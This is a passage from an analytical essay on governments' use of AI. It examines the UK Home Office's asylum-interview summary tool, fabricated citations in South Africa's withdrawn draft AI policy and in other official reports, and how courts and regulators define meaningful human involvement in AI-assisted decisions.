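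This argument is reasonable. Reading long transcripts is tiring, and an official who returns to a file after several weeks may need a reminder of what the claim is about. Officials' own notes leave things out too. If the decision-maker then reads the whole transcript carefully, a gap in the summary should do limited harm.

Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, doubts that both of the Home Office's claims can be true. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the 23 minutes came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes further than the evidence, because people may read a document faster when they already know what it is about. But the evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript the officials read, so the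 time saved could come from faster reading, skipping or both.

An official who reads every page may still miss the summary's mistakes. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that caseworkers do not have to check the tool's output against the original material. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since caseworkers can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. Comparison was also harder in the pilot version, because the designers had kept the tool simple by leaving out references to the relevant parts of the transcript. Some users reported that the tool saved them little time as a result.

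Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* raises another objection to the tool, that writing a summary helps officials order their thoughts. An official who summarises an interview must decide which events matter and notice where the account is unclear, but an official given a finished summary can skip that work. The pilot found no difference in the quality of decisions, but its sample was small and the summaries had been screened, so it cannot rule out that skipping this work leads to worse decisions.

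### Checks since the tool went live

The Home Office began using the tool in late April 2026. By the end of July, its subject specialists had checked 203 summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 with no published result. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group calculates that 15% of the sample failed at the second stage. It describes both this figure and the 22% as much higher than the 9% in the pilot. The 15% is probably the better estimate of how many summaries were unfit for use, because two reviews support it. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate would probably lie between about 10% and 20%. The comparison with the pilot is weaker than it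 looks because the Home Office has not shown that the specialists applied the same test both times.

The current test also gives little weight to omissions. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which is whether the summary includes the most important facts from the interview. The Home Office told a freedom of information requester that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or lower for consistency. A poor relevance score alone does not fail a summary. A specialist could decide that a serious omission makes the summary useless, but the published rule does not require this. The failure rate may therefore understate the problem that Doshi-Velez and Glassman consider most serious.

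The specialists saw only a small fraction of the tool's output. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases in the four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the real proportion could differ. Staff can also report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. This could mean that staff do not notice serious errors or are too busy to report them. It could also mean that serious errors are rare, but the specialists' results make that hard to believe.

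It is also uncertain whether the tool has made the system faster. Open Rights Group found that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases all affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slowed decisions, but they also show no visible improvement from the 23 minutes saved per transcript.

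### What the claimant can see

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see or correct the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI in their case. The person best placed to notice an omission therefore cannot check for one. In the earlier example, the claimant would know at once that the police had asked for him by name and that he had only been guessing about the month.

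Open Rights Group commissioned *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by three barristers, and published it in March 2026. The barristers argue that the tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider, rather than just organising the interview record, and may filter out crucial facts. The law requires decision-makers to consider all the material facts. The barristers also criticise the 9% figure because the Home Office did not explain how it measured accuracy or whether the errors were inventions or faults in summarising.

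The barristers concluded that the Home Office's use of its asylum tools is likely to be unlawful. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, their concerns include procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. The data protection concern is that claimants have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The Home Office could reply that claimants can already correct the transcript, and that decisions rest on the transcript. That reply depends on evidence that officials read the transcript in full. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and it predates the tool's general use.

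No independent body has inspected the tool. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) repeated WIRED's report that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for the following year. The inspector would not confirm whether the tools were under consideration. A Home Office spokesperson said the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

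### Noveck's standards for summaries of public input

Beth Simone Noveck, who is developing a course for public servants on AI and public engagement, offers a set of standards for automated synthesis of public input. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy in August 2026, she argues that such synthesis is never neutral, because each time a tool compresses what people have said, it affects what officials can see and what the institution learns.

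Noveck does not want governments to stop using these tools. She points out that governments already collect far more comments, complaints and survey answers than they can process, and that much of this material has no effect. AI makes it practical to read all of it. The three versions of the high street consultation show that human summaries are not neutral either, so her argument is a reason to set standards for all summaries, whether people or AI write them.

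She proposes five:

- fidelity to what people actually said
- preservation of plurality and disagreement
- traceability to the underlying evidence
- contestability by the people represented
- a clear connection between what the government hears and what it decides.

In the high street example, all three summaries would meet the first standard if fidelity meant only that each sentence was true. The second would require the council to report the 22 conditions and the four objections about the pharmacy alongside the total for support. Traceability would let a councillor follow each statement back to particular responses. This is a good way to check what a summary includes, but it does not reveal responses that the summary left out. Contestability helps here because the four people who mentioned the pharmacy could read the report and see that their objection was missing. The last standard would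 require the council to explain what it did about that objection.

The asylum tool falls short of Noveck's standard for contestability, and the pilot version fell short of her standard for traceability. She wrote these standards for public input, but an asylum claimant has at least as much reason to challenge an account of what they said as someone who answered a consultation.

The standards do not settle how much disagreement a short summary should preserve, and no summary can keep every distinction in 50,000 responses. To help officials decide, Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest showing them the material that the model left out, sorted into groups. An official could quickly dismiss a group of greetings and sign-offs, but might stop at a group of comments from carers whose problems had seemed too varied for the model to combine. They prefer this to asking a model to summarise its own omissions,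 since the second summary could be wrong too. Officials would still have to judge which omissions mattered.

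## Drafting text and references

An official can check a summary against the original text, but a newly drafted passage may have no source text to check it against. If an official asks a model for two paragraphs on youth unemployment with references, the result can read like research even though nobody has looked anything up. Some of the references may be to works that do not exist. Researchers call these fabricated or hallucinated citations.

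Models also make it easy to reverse the usual order of analysis, in which an analyst reads the evidence and then writes what it supports. An official can write the conclusion first and ask a model for references to back it up, and the model will usually provide some.

### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference one piece at a time, like any other text. If a user asks for a source on regulating AI in South Africa, the model produces a surname that suits the subject, then a recent year, a title built from words common in such titles, a journal, and volume and page numbers. It chooses each piece because that piece is likely to follow the earlier ones. This usually produces the correct reference for a famous paper, because the same reference appears many times in the training text. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned the general form of a reference but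 not the details of that one.

South Africa's draft AI policy, published in April 2026, cited an article by Babatunde and Mnguni in volume 2, issue 3 of the *AI Policy Journal*, pages 143 to 156. Journalists could find no evidence that this journal exists, according to News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Other fabricated references are harder to spot because a reviewer who recognises the authors' names may not check further. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that fabricated citations often attached real authors' names to fictitious titles.

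Later training can make the problem worse. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this process can penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed replies. A model trained this way is more likely to offer a doubtful reference than to reply that it has none.

### What search changes

Many tools now search the web or a database before they answer and add the results to the prompt, so the model can copy a real reference instead of reconstructing one from patterns. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes searching first as the design choice most associated with lower fabrication.

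In *GhostCite* (2026), a comparison of 13 models, online search had no consistent effect on the share of invalid citations. One possible reason is that a model can still alter details as it writes. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt the records it retrieves, for instance by combining the title of one search result with the authors of another. A safer design would let the model choose a record and have ordinary software copy the reference from it unchanged.

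Search also changes what reviewers need to look for. If every listed work is real, the main remaining risk is that a work does not support the sentence that cites it.

### How often models fabricate citations

In the GhostCite tests, the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. George describes a 2025 experiment in *JMIR Mental Health* in which GPT-4o fabricated about one in five citations. Nearly two-thirds were either fabricated or contained errors. Fabrication was more common on specialised topics, where an official is also less likely to notice a false title.

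These studies supersede Walters and Wilder's figures for fabricated citations (55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4), which many articles still repeat. Developers have released newer models since these studies too, so a department would learn more by testing the tool it uses.

Far fewer false references survive to publication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences. The share of papers with fabricated citations rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These are percentages of papers, not references, and they include only errors that remained after authors and reviewers who specialise in this technology had a chance to remove them.

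A low rate of fabricated citations can still matter in a long reference list. If a model supplies all 67 references in a report and has a 1% chance of inventing each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is 1 − 0.99^67, or about 49%.

### Three checks on a citation

Suppose a report cites an article for the claim that free bus passes reduce youth unemployment. A reviewer has to confirm that the article exists, that the reference gives its details correctly, and that the article supports the claim.

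Software can automate most of the checks on whether an article exists and whether its details are right. It can look up the title in a database of publishers' records, such as Crossref, and compare the authors, year, journal and page numbers. But government reports often cite submissions, web pages and unpublished papers that these databases don't cover. Some of the 67 entries on the South African list, for example, were submissions to the government's own inquiry. News24 could not establish exactly how many of the 67 were fictitious, but it found at least six, partly by asking journal editors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who built software to find fabricated citations, flagged at least four in the policy, according to Techdirt.

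Knowing which check a reference failed is useful because a wrong page number on a real article suggests only carelessness, but fabricated citations tend to have several errors at once. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 false citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were total fabrications, and all 100 had more than one wrong detail.

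A reader has to understand both the report and the article to judge whether the article supports the claim. The bus article might be real and correctly cited but show only that young people with passes applied for more jobs. The reviewer would have to notice that the report had treated applying for a job as getting one. An official who only clicks on the link will confirm that the article exists and miss the error. A model can pick out the relevant passage and suggest whether it supports the claim, but that suggestion is also an interpretation that someone needs to check.

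### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department began work on the AI policy in 2024. According to The Next Web, the draft went through civil servants, consultations, a ministerial review and then Cabinet without anyone verifying the references. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reports that Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March and at a special sitting on 1 April, and that the department published it for comment in the Government Gazette on 10 April.

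Outsiders found the errors within about two weeks. The organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft, and News24 published its findings the next day, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. One false reference cited the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor told News24 that the journal had never published the article or anything by Burman, one of the two listed authors.

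The department first described the errors as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. But when Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the policy's integrity and credibility. IOL News reports that he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance".

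BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* reports that the department then suspended two officials, without naming them, and blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools". At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two had acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used in editing the document, which nobody had disclosed at the time. She traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish as background material. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, she would not confirm it.

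The Chilean explanation is hard to reconcile with the references. Of the five that News24 printed as examples, four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". A Chilean policy document would have little reason to cite them. ChatGPT might have adapted Chilean references to a South African subject, or invented new ones during editing, but the hearing did not settle this.

Members of Parliament worried that the two officials would become scapegoats for a wider lack of oversight. Malatsi told them that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and ITWeb quotes him admitting that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He and the department took full responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight". The MPs' concern was reasonable, because even if the suspended officials put the false references in, everyone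 who later approved the draft had a chance to catch them.

### What has happened since the withdrawal

Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the draft AI policy in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice in the Gazette of 12 June made it official, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*. Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the policy, including its evidence and references. The department remains responsible for the drafting.

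In July, the two officials were still on precautionary suspension, according to SABC News' *Malatsi expects revised AI policy report within weeks*. Jordan-Dyani had told Parliament that suspension was not a finding of guilt and that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks.

The timetable has also slipped. In May, the department planned to take a new draft to Cabinet in November and December 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, but it now aims to reach Cabinet by March 2027. It was due to update Parliament's communications committee on 17 November, but the official responsible for the policy said she had no mandate to lead the delegation, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The committee postponed the briefing. The drafting team had until the end of November to give Malatsi a revised text.

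### The US health report and ENISA's threat reports

In May 2025, the White House released a "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. It came from a commission that included cabinet members and was chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that some of the studies the report cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that dozens of its footnotes carried a marker associated with ChatGPT.

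The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed the errors on "formatting issues", which held no one responsible for the evidence. The administration posted a revised version within hours. The marker alone does not prove that ChatGPT invented a study, since it can also appear on a link to a real one. But formatting cannot explain a citation to a study that does not exist, because there is no correct reference to restore.

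ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with two reports on cyber threats that it published in 2025. According to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. That is about 5%, counting faulty references of any kind, whereas at least 9% of the references in South Africa's draft policy were fictitious.

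ENISA had released both reports under its own name, so its internal checks had missed the errors. It admitted that the reports contained AI-generated sources and later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links. George does not mention the agency holding any official responsible. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, blamed ENISA's process, which she said had no mandatory verification step or clear rule on using AI.

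### What a false reference reveals about the rest of a report

A false reference may be a superficial mistake in a document whose argument is sound. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs took this position on its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, days after Malatsi withdrew the AI policy. The white paper was the second Cabinet-approved document in less than a week found to contain fabricated sources (McLeod, 2026). News24 found problems with 102 of its 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026).

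Home Affairs suspended two senior officials and withdrew the reference list, but kept the white paper. It said the body of the text did not cite the list, so someone appeared to have generated it and attached it "after the fact". The department therefore maintained that the body still accurately reflected the government's position, MyBroadband reports.

This defence is partly right. A white paper sets out what a government intends to do, and a worthless reference list does not change that intention. The policy may also rest on legal advice, consultation and experience that the list would never have shown. But the defence does not show that good evidence supports the government's position. If nobody used the listed works, the list also misled readers about how the department prepared the policy, and would have done so even if every work had been real.

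The other possibility is that nobody read the evidence before stating the conclusion. This explanation fits the AI policy better, because its argument relied more on its references. Daily Maverick reports that the false sources affected three of the policy's six pillars. For example, the draft cited a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" to justify its category of high-risk AI and plan for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The article does not exist, so nobody can have based either proposal on it. The proposals could still be sensible, since the draft loosely followed the European Union's AI Act, but the department would need real evidence to show that they suited South Africa.

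Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 check the references, said that doubt would now spread to the whole document. A fabricated citation reveals a weakness in how the document was prepared, which is a good reason to check the rest more carefully, although it does not prove that any other claim is false.

South Africa's Labour Court considered a similar argument in a case described in ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*. The chairperson of a municipal disciplinary hearing had cited legal authorities that the court could not verify, but the municipality argued that the legal principles in his ruling remained sound. The court rejected this, found initial evidence that he had failed to apply his mind to the issues, and paused the hearing. The judge had not established where the citations came from, but said that if an AI assistant had generated them, "the ruling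 cannot stand". The case supports the second reading but does not settle it for government reports, because a ruling depends on legal authorities more directly than a policy paper depends on academic articles.

Earlier drafts can help show whether a conclusion depended on a false reference. If a draft contained the conclusion and its supporting evidence before someone added the reference, removing the reference may do little harm. If the conclusion was added with the reference, or never had any other support, someone needs to examine the evidence from the start.

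Reviewers can also scrutinise a policy without examining its evidence. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quotes Malatsi as saying that his office had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft. But he conceded that his office had not scrutinised the sources, and Whitehead (2026) used his remark as the headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

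## The rule that AI may assist but not decide

People approved South Africa's draft AI policy at every stage, from the civil servants who worked on it to the Cabinet, and nobody claimed that ChatGPT had decided anything. Formally, this satisfies the rule that AI may assist but not decide. But Malatsi admitted that he and his department had not verified each reference. Whether they followed the rule depends on how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

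### How governments word the principle

The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* says that "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions." The people in charge of a service should be able to understand, challenge and override the system's outputs. Officials must review outputs before using them, and must not rely on AI where nobody can explain or properly review a decision. These rules forbid officials from blaming the system for a bad decision or using output that nobody has checked, but they do not forbid letting a tool choose what an official reads first.

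The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Adoption of AI in the public sector* is more specific about who is responsible. Under this guidance, the officials who own the work, rather than IT specialists, "remain responsible for decisions assisted by machines" and must understand both what goes into the tool and what comes out. An official who approved a ranked list of evidence without knowing what the tool had to choose from would break this rule, even if the list was good. The agency also suggests requiring a human decision before any outcome that could go against a citizen or business.

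The UK wording comes from data protection law. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, does not count a token gesture or "rubber stamp" as meaningful. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Rubber-stamping is not always unlawful, but the law then treats the decision as automated, which can give the person affected extra rights.

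### Three readings

All three governments let AI prepare the material for a decision. They do not fully specify what the official must then do, and the principle can be read in at least three ways.

Under the signature reading, an authorised person only needs to have approved the result. Under the power reading, that person must also have been able to change the result before it took effect, and have known enough to tell whether it needed changing. Under the own-view reading, the person must also have formed a view of the evidence itself, not only of the tool's output.

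Most of the official wording fits the power reading. The ICO went further in a 2019 statement. It expected reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and also to weigh up and interpret it. This is close to the own-view reading but not quite the same, because someone can weigh up a recommendation without looking at the evidence behind it.

The readings give different results for three common uses of AI.

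| Use of AI | Signature reading | Power reading | Own-view reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official accepts a theme list unchanged | Satisfied | Satisfied if the official saw enough of the responses to notice a missing theme | Satisfied if the official read a sample and reached a view on what the themes should be |
| An official writes from evidence that a tool has ranked | Satisfied | Satisfied if the official knew how the tool ranked the items and could check the low-ranked ones | Satisfied for the items the official read, but not for the whole set |
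| An officer approves a tool's first assessment | Satisfied | Satisfied if the officer had the full application and time to disagree | Satisfied if the officer also assessed the application directly |

An official who accepts a theme list unchanged may have reviewed it carefully. The finished report would look the same whether the official glanced at the list or read 200 responses and found that it fit them well. In the Scottish test of Consult, staff had example responses and a longer list of themes to compare with the shorter one, so they had a basis for making changes.

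The ranked evidence is harder to judge. Suppose a tool ranks 400 documents on rural bus services, and an official carefully reads the top 30. If the tool ranked statistical studies above passengers' letters, the official could form a thoughtful view of the statistics without learning that the buses arrive after the school day has started. The official would have reached that view independently, but from evidence the tool selected.

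Inside Housing reports that three English councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, are testing a prototype that sorts householder planning applications, such as those for loft conversions, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. The government hopes to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four. A qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. Murray, the digital government minister, said the aim was not to replace "the expertise and judgement of planning professionals".

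These officers have the authority and competence to disagree, but whether they form their own view may depend on what they look at first. An officer who starts with the drawings has something to compare the assessment with, but one who starts with the assessment's conclusion of "no significant loss of light to neighbours" may only look for reasons to reject it. The shorter decision time cannot show which happens, because an application may spend much of the eight weeks waiting in a queue.

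The signature reading is too weak to be useful, because all three uses satisfy it however little the official did. The own-view reading is too strict to apply to everyone who approves a report. Ministers rarely read the responses to a consultation, so much of government would have failed it even before AI. The power reading is the most workable minimum for the person who signs. But an official can satisfy it by having the power and information to change a result, without using them, and how often reviewers do use them is a question for experiments.

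### How a tool can shape a decision without making it

DSIT's statement that Consult makes no decisions may be true, but it does not answer the main objection to the principle. The objection has two premises:

1. An official's decision rests on the material that the official sees.
2. The tool settles what the official sees.

A tool can therefore shape a decision through what its summary includes, even though a person makes the decision. In the high street example, a councillor who read only that two-thirds of respondents supported the closure might approve it as proposed. If the councillor had also read about the pharmacy, they might have asked for disabled parking.

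Officials also rely on experience, legal advice and what colleagues tell them, and a defender of the tool could deny the first premise on that ground. But the argument requires only that the material make some difference, and there would be little point in preparing it if it made none.

The second premise is easier to deny. A tool does not determine what officials see if they also read the originals. The Home Office defends its asylum summaries on the grounds that decision-makers must read all the evidence. The Department for Transport relies on a less demanding safeguard, in which officials read a random sample that the tool does not influence.

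A random sample is more likely to include common views than rare ones. If officials read 200 responses chosen at random, a view that 2% of respondents hold has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.98^200). A view that 50 people hold in a consultation of 50,000 has only about an 18% chance. Officials who rely on a sample can therefore say that the tool doesn't control whether they see the main themes, but they can't say this about an unusual safety problem. Even for the main themes, the claim is true only if officials actually read the original responses, rather than just having access to them.

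Defenders of the rule can also accept that AI shapes decisions and argue that this is harmless. Maps, statistics and search engines shape decisions too, and nobody thinks a map decides where to build a road. This is a fair point about the word "decide". But if the rule means only that a person made the final choice, the public probably takes more reassurance from it than it justifies, because it doesn't show how much of the result came from the tool.

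### SCHUFA and the credit score

Courts have had to work out where preparation ends and a decision begins. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

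Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend.

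The judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They rejected the idea that the score was only a preparatory act, because this reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, since it would not be the decision-maker, and the bank generally could not, because it would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

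According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, the score counted as a decision because of how the court found that lenders used it. A score that banks gave little weight might not have counted. The ruling therefore supports the objection that a tool's effect depends on how people use its output, whatever its makers call it.

The ruling does not settle the question for reports, because Article 22 protects people from decisions about them as individuals. A theme list about water regulation is not a decision about any of the respondents. A low credit score also points to one outcome, whereas ministers could respond to "nationalisation, 19%" in many ways. The asylum summaries are a closer match, since each concerns one person and a decision that matters greatly to them. A court would still need to know how strongly decision-makers rely on the summary. UK courts may consider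 the ruling, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

In Australia, an official letter announced a decision that no official had made. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system then produced a letter stating that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest.

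Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then told him it had sent the letter in error, and it refused to cancel most of the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest. They said a decision required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

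Justice Kerr disagreed. He compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong text and signs it without checking. He thought an agency could not disown such a letter by pointing to what the officer had been thinking. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as machines take over parts of the work. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stood. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

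Pintarich was about whether somebody had used a legal power to cancel a charge, and publishing a report does not usually involve a power of that kind. An official who approves a report still reaches a conclusion, that the department should publish it, even without thinking about every theme. The majority also accepted that its general account of a decision might not apply to every issue.

If the majority's approach applied to reports, a department could disown a misleading theme by proving that nobody had thought about it, and officials would have a better excuse if they reviewed the report less carefully. Kerr's approach avoids this by holding an agency to what it issues. The majority thought that cases like Pintarich's were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this in 2018, and that doubt is more justified now that officials use language models to write text every day.

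### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

UK law has had its own test for solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

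Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes profiling as the stage before a decision. The test therefore covers the preparation of a decision as well as its final approval.

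The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who could have objected but just signed would probably meet that test. Parliament chose different words for other organisations, so "meaningful" presumably requires more than an opportunity.

The ICO's interpretation matches the power reading, but the updated guidance it consulted on between March and May 2026 was still a draft. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A related statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

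An Austrian ruling suggests what evidence an organisation could offer. According to Shoosmiths, the court looked at whether staff were trained in independent assessment, routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people affected. It also considered whether those people had a right to an independent review. A department could show most of this with documents, which are more convincing than a reviewer's memory of having paid attention.

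The Act also weakened one reason for involving people early. The old rules let organisations fully automate significant decisions only in limited circumstances, so including a person was safer. Shoosmiths argues that this incentive now remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions. Asylum interviews contain a lot of this information, so the Home Office still has a strong legal reason to make sure its officials' involvement is meaningful.

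Most government reports fall outside the test because, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the rules apply only to a significant decision about a person. The draft guidance defines "decision" broadly, and Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary, quotes a definition that includes conclusions that may "influence actions taken". That could describe a theme list, but a theme list would not be a significant decision about an individual, unlike a refusal of asylum. A department could still choose to apply the same standard to its reports by checking that someone with enough authority and knowledge could have changed the theme list before the minister relied on it.

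### The comparison with a junior official

Defenders of these tools often answer more simply that senior officials have always relied on material that somebody else filtered. A junior official reads the responses and writes two pages, and a minister decides on the basis of those pages. In Pintarich's case, for example, Celantano wrote a memo in April 2015 recommending what to do about the interest, and a more senior officer approved it. The trial judge treated the decision as the senior officer's.

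The comparison is sound up to a point. A minister cannot see what a junior left out of a briefing or what a tool left out of a summary. Juniors get tired, misread things and sometimes write what they think the minister wants to hear. If tools can shape decisions without making them, so can juniors, and nobody proposes to abolish briefings. Tools are also easier to test. Rickman could change the gender in hundreds of care records and run the same models again, but a junior who had read the first version of a file could not read the second without remembering the first.

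A senior official can, however, ask a junior what they left out, which responses they hesitated over and whether anything surprised them. The junior can answer from memory of reading the material. A language model will also generate answers to these questions, but like the reasons Consult gives for its labels, they may not reflect what the model actually did.

Celantano's evidence in court shows why being able to question a person matters. He could not explain the sentence in the template, but he said that he had not read the letter and had not decided to cancel the interest. The judges could test his account against a note he had made at the time, which recorded that the tax office was still considering the request. They could not have learned what he had intended from the template, even if they had a complete copy.

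A junior civil servant also has duties that a tool does not. They can refuse to put their name to a misleading summary, or warn the minister, unprompted, that the consultation question confused people. They can face discipline for a careless briefing and remember the mistake when they write the next one. Developers can correct a tool only after someone notices the problem and reports it. Until then, the fault can affect every department that uses the tool, whereas a junior's bad habits affect only their own briefings.

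The comparison is weakest when nobody has read the evidence. A traditional briefing came from at least one person who had read the responses and formed a view of them, even if the minister had not. If a junior now passes on a tool's summary after checking only that it reads well, the minister still receives two pages, but no one in the department may know what the responses said. Before relying on the comparison, a senior official therefore has to find out whether the junior read the responses or only the summary.

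## What human reviewers catch and miss

A junior official may check a tool's summary against every response and still miss its mistakes. How well human review protects a report depends on how many mistakes reviewers find. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of checking.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a department consults farmers about a new grant for planting hedges, and a tool summarises the responses as "Farmers broadly welcomed the grant." A reviewer has to compare this with what the farmers wrote, judge whether "broadly welcomed" is fair, and notice omissions, such as tenant farmers saying they could not apply without their landlord's consent. The reviewer must then decide whether to change the sentence. The tenants' problem may be too minor for a two-page summary, or it may be the main thing the minister needs to know.

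Comparing a sentence with its source is the easiest of these tasks because the reviewer knows what to look up. Omissions are harder to find because no sentence in the summary points to them. The reviewer has to start from the responses, work out what the summary should contain, and look for each point.

AI reviewers are especially bad at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. They removed, added or altered one fact in a note and checked whether the model scored the flawed version lower than the other. Eight reviewer setups scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

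It is less clear whether people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. But the doctors were checking replies to patients' messages, so they had little to read and already knew what a safe reply should include. A reviewer with a 50-page transcript or 10,000 responses has neither advantage. Omissions are probably harder to catch in government reports, but that is an inference from the task, and the doctors' results do not support it.

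### Experiments on people checking AI output

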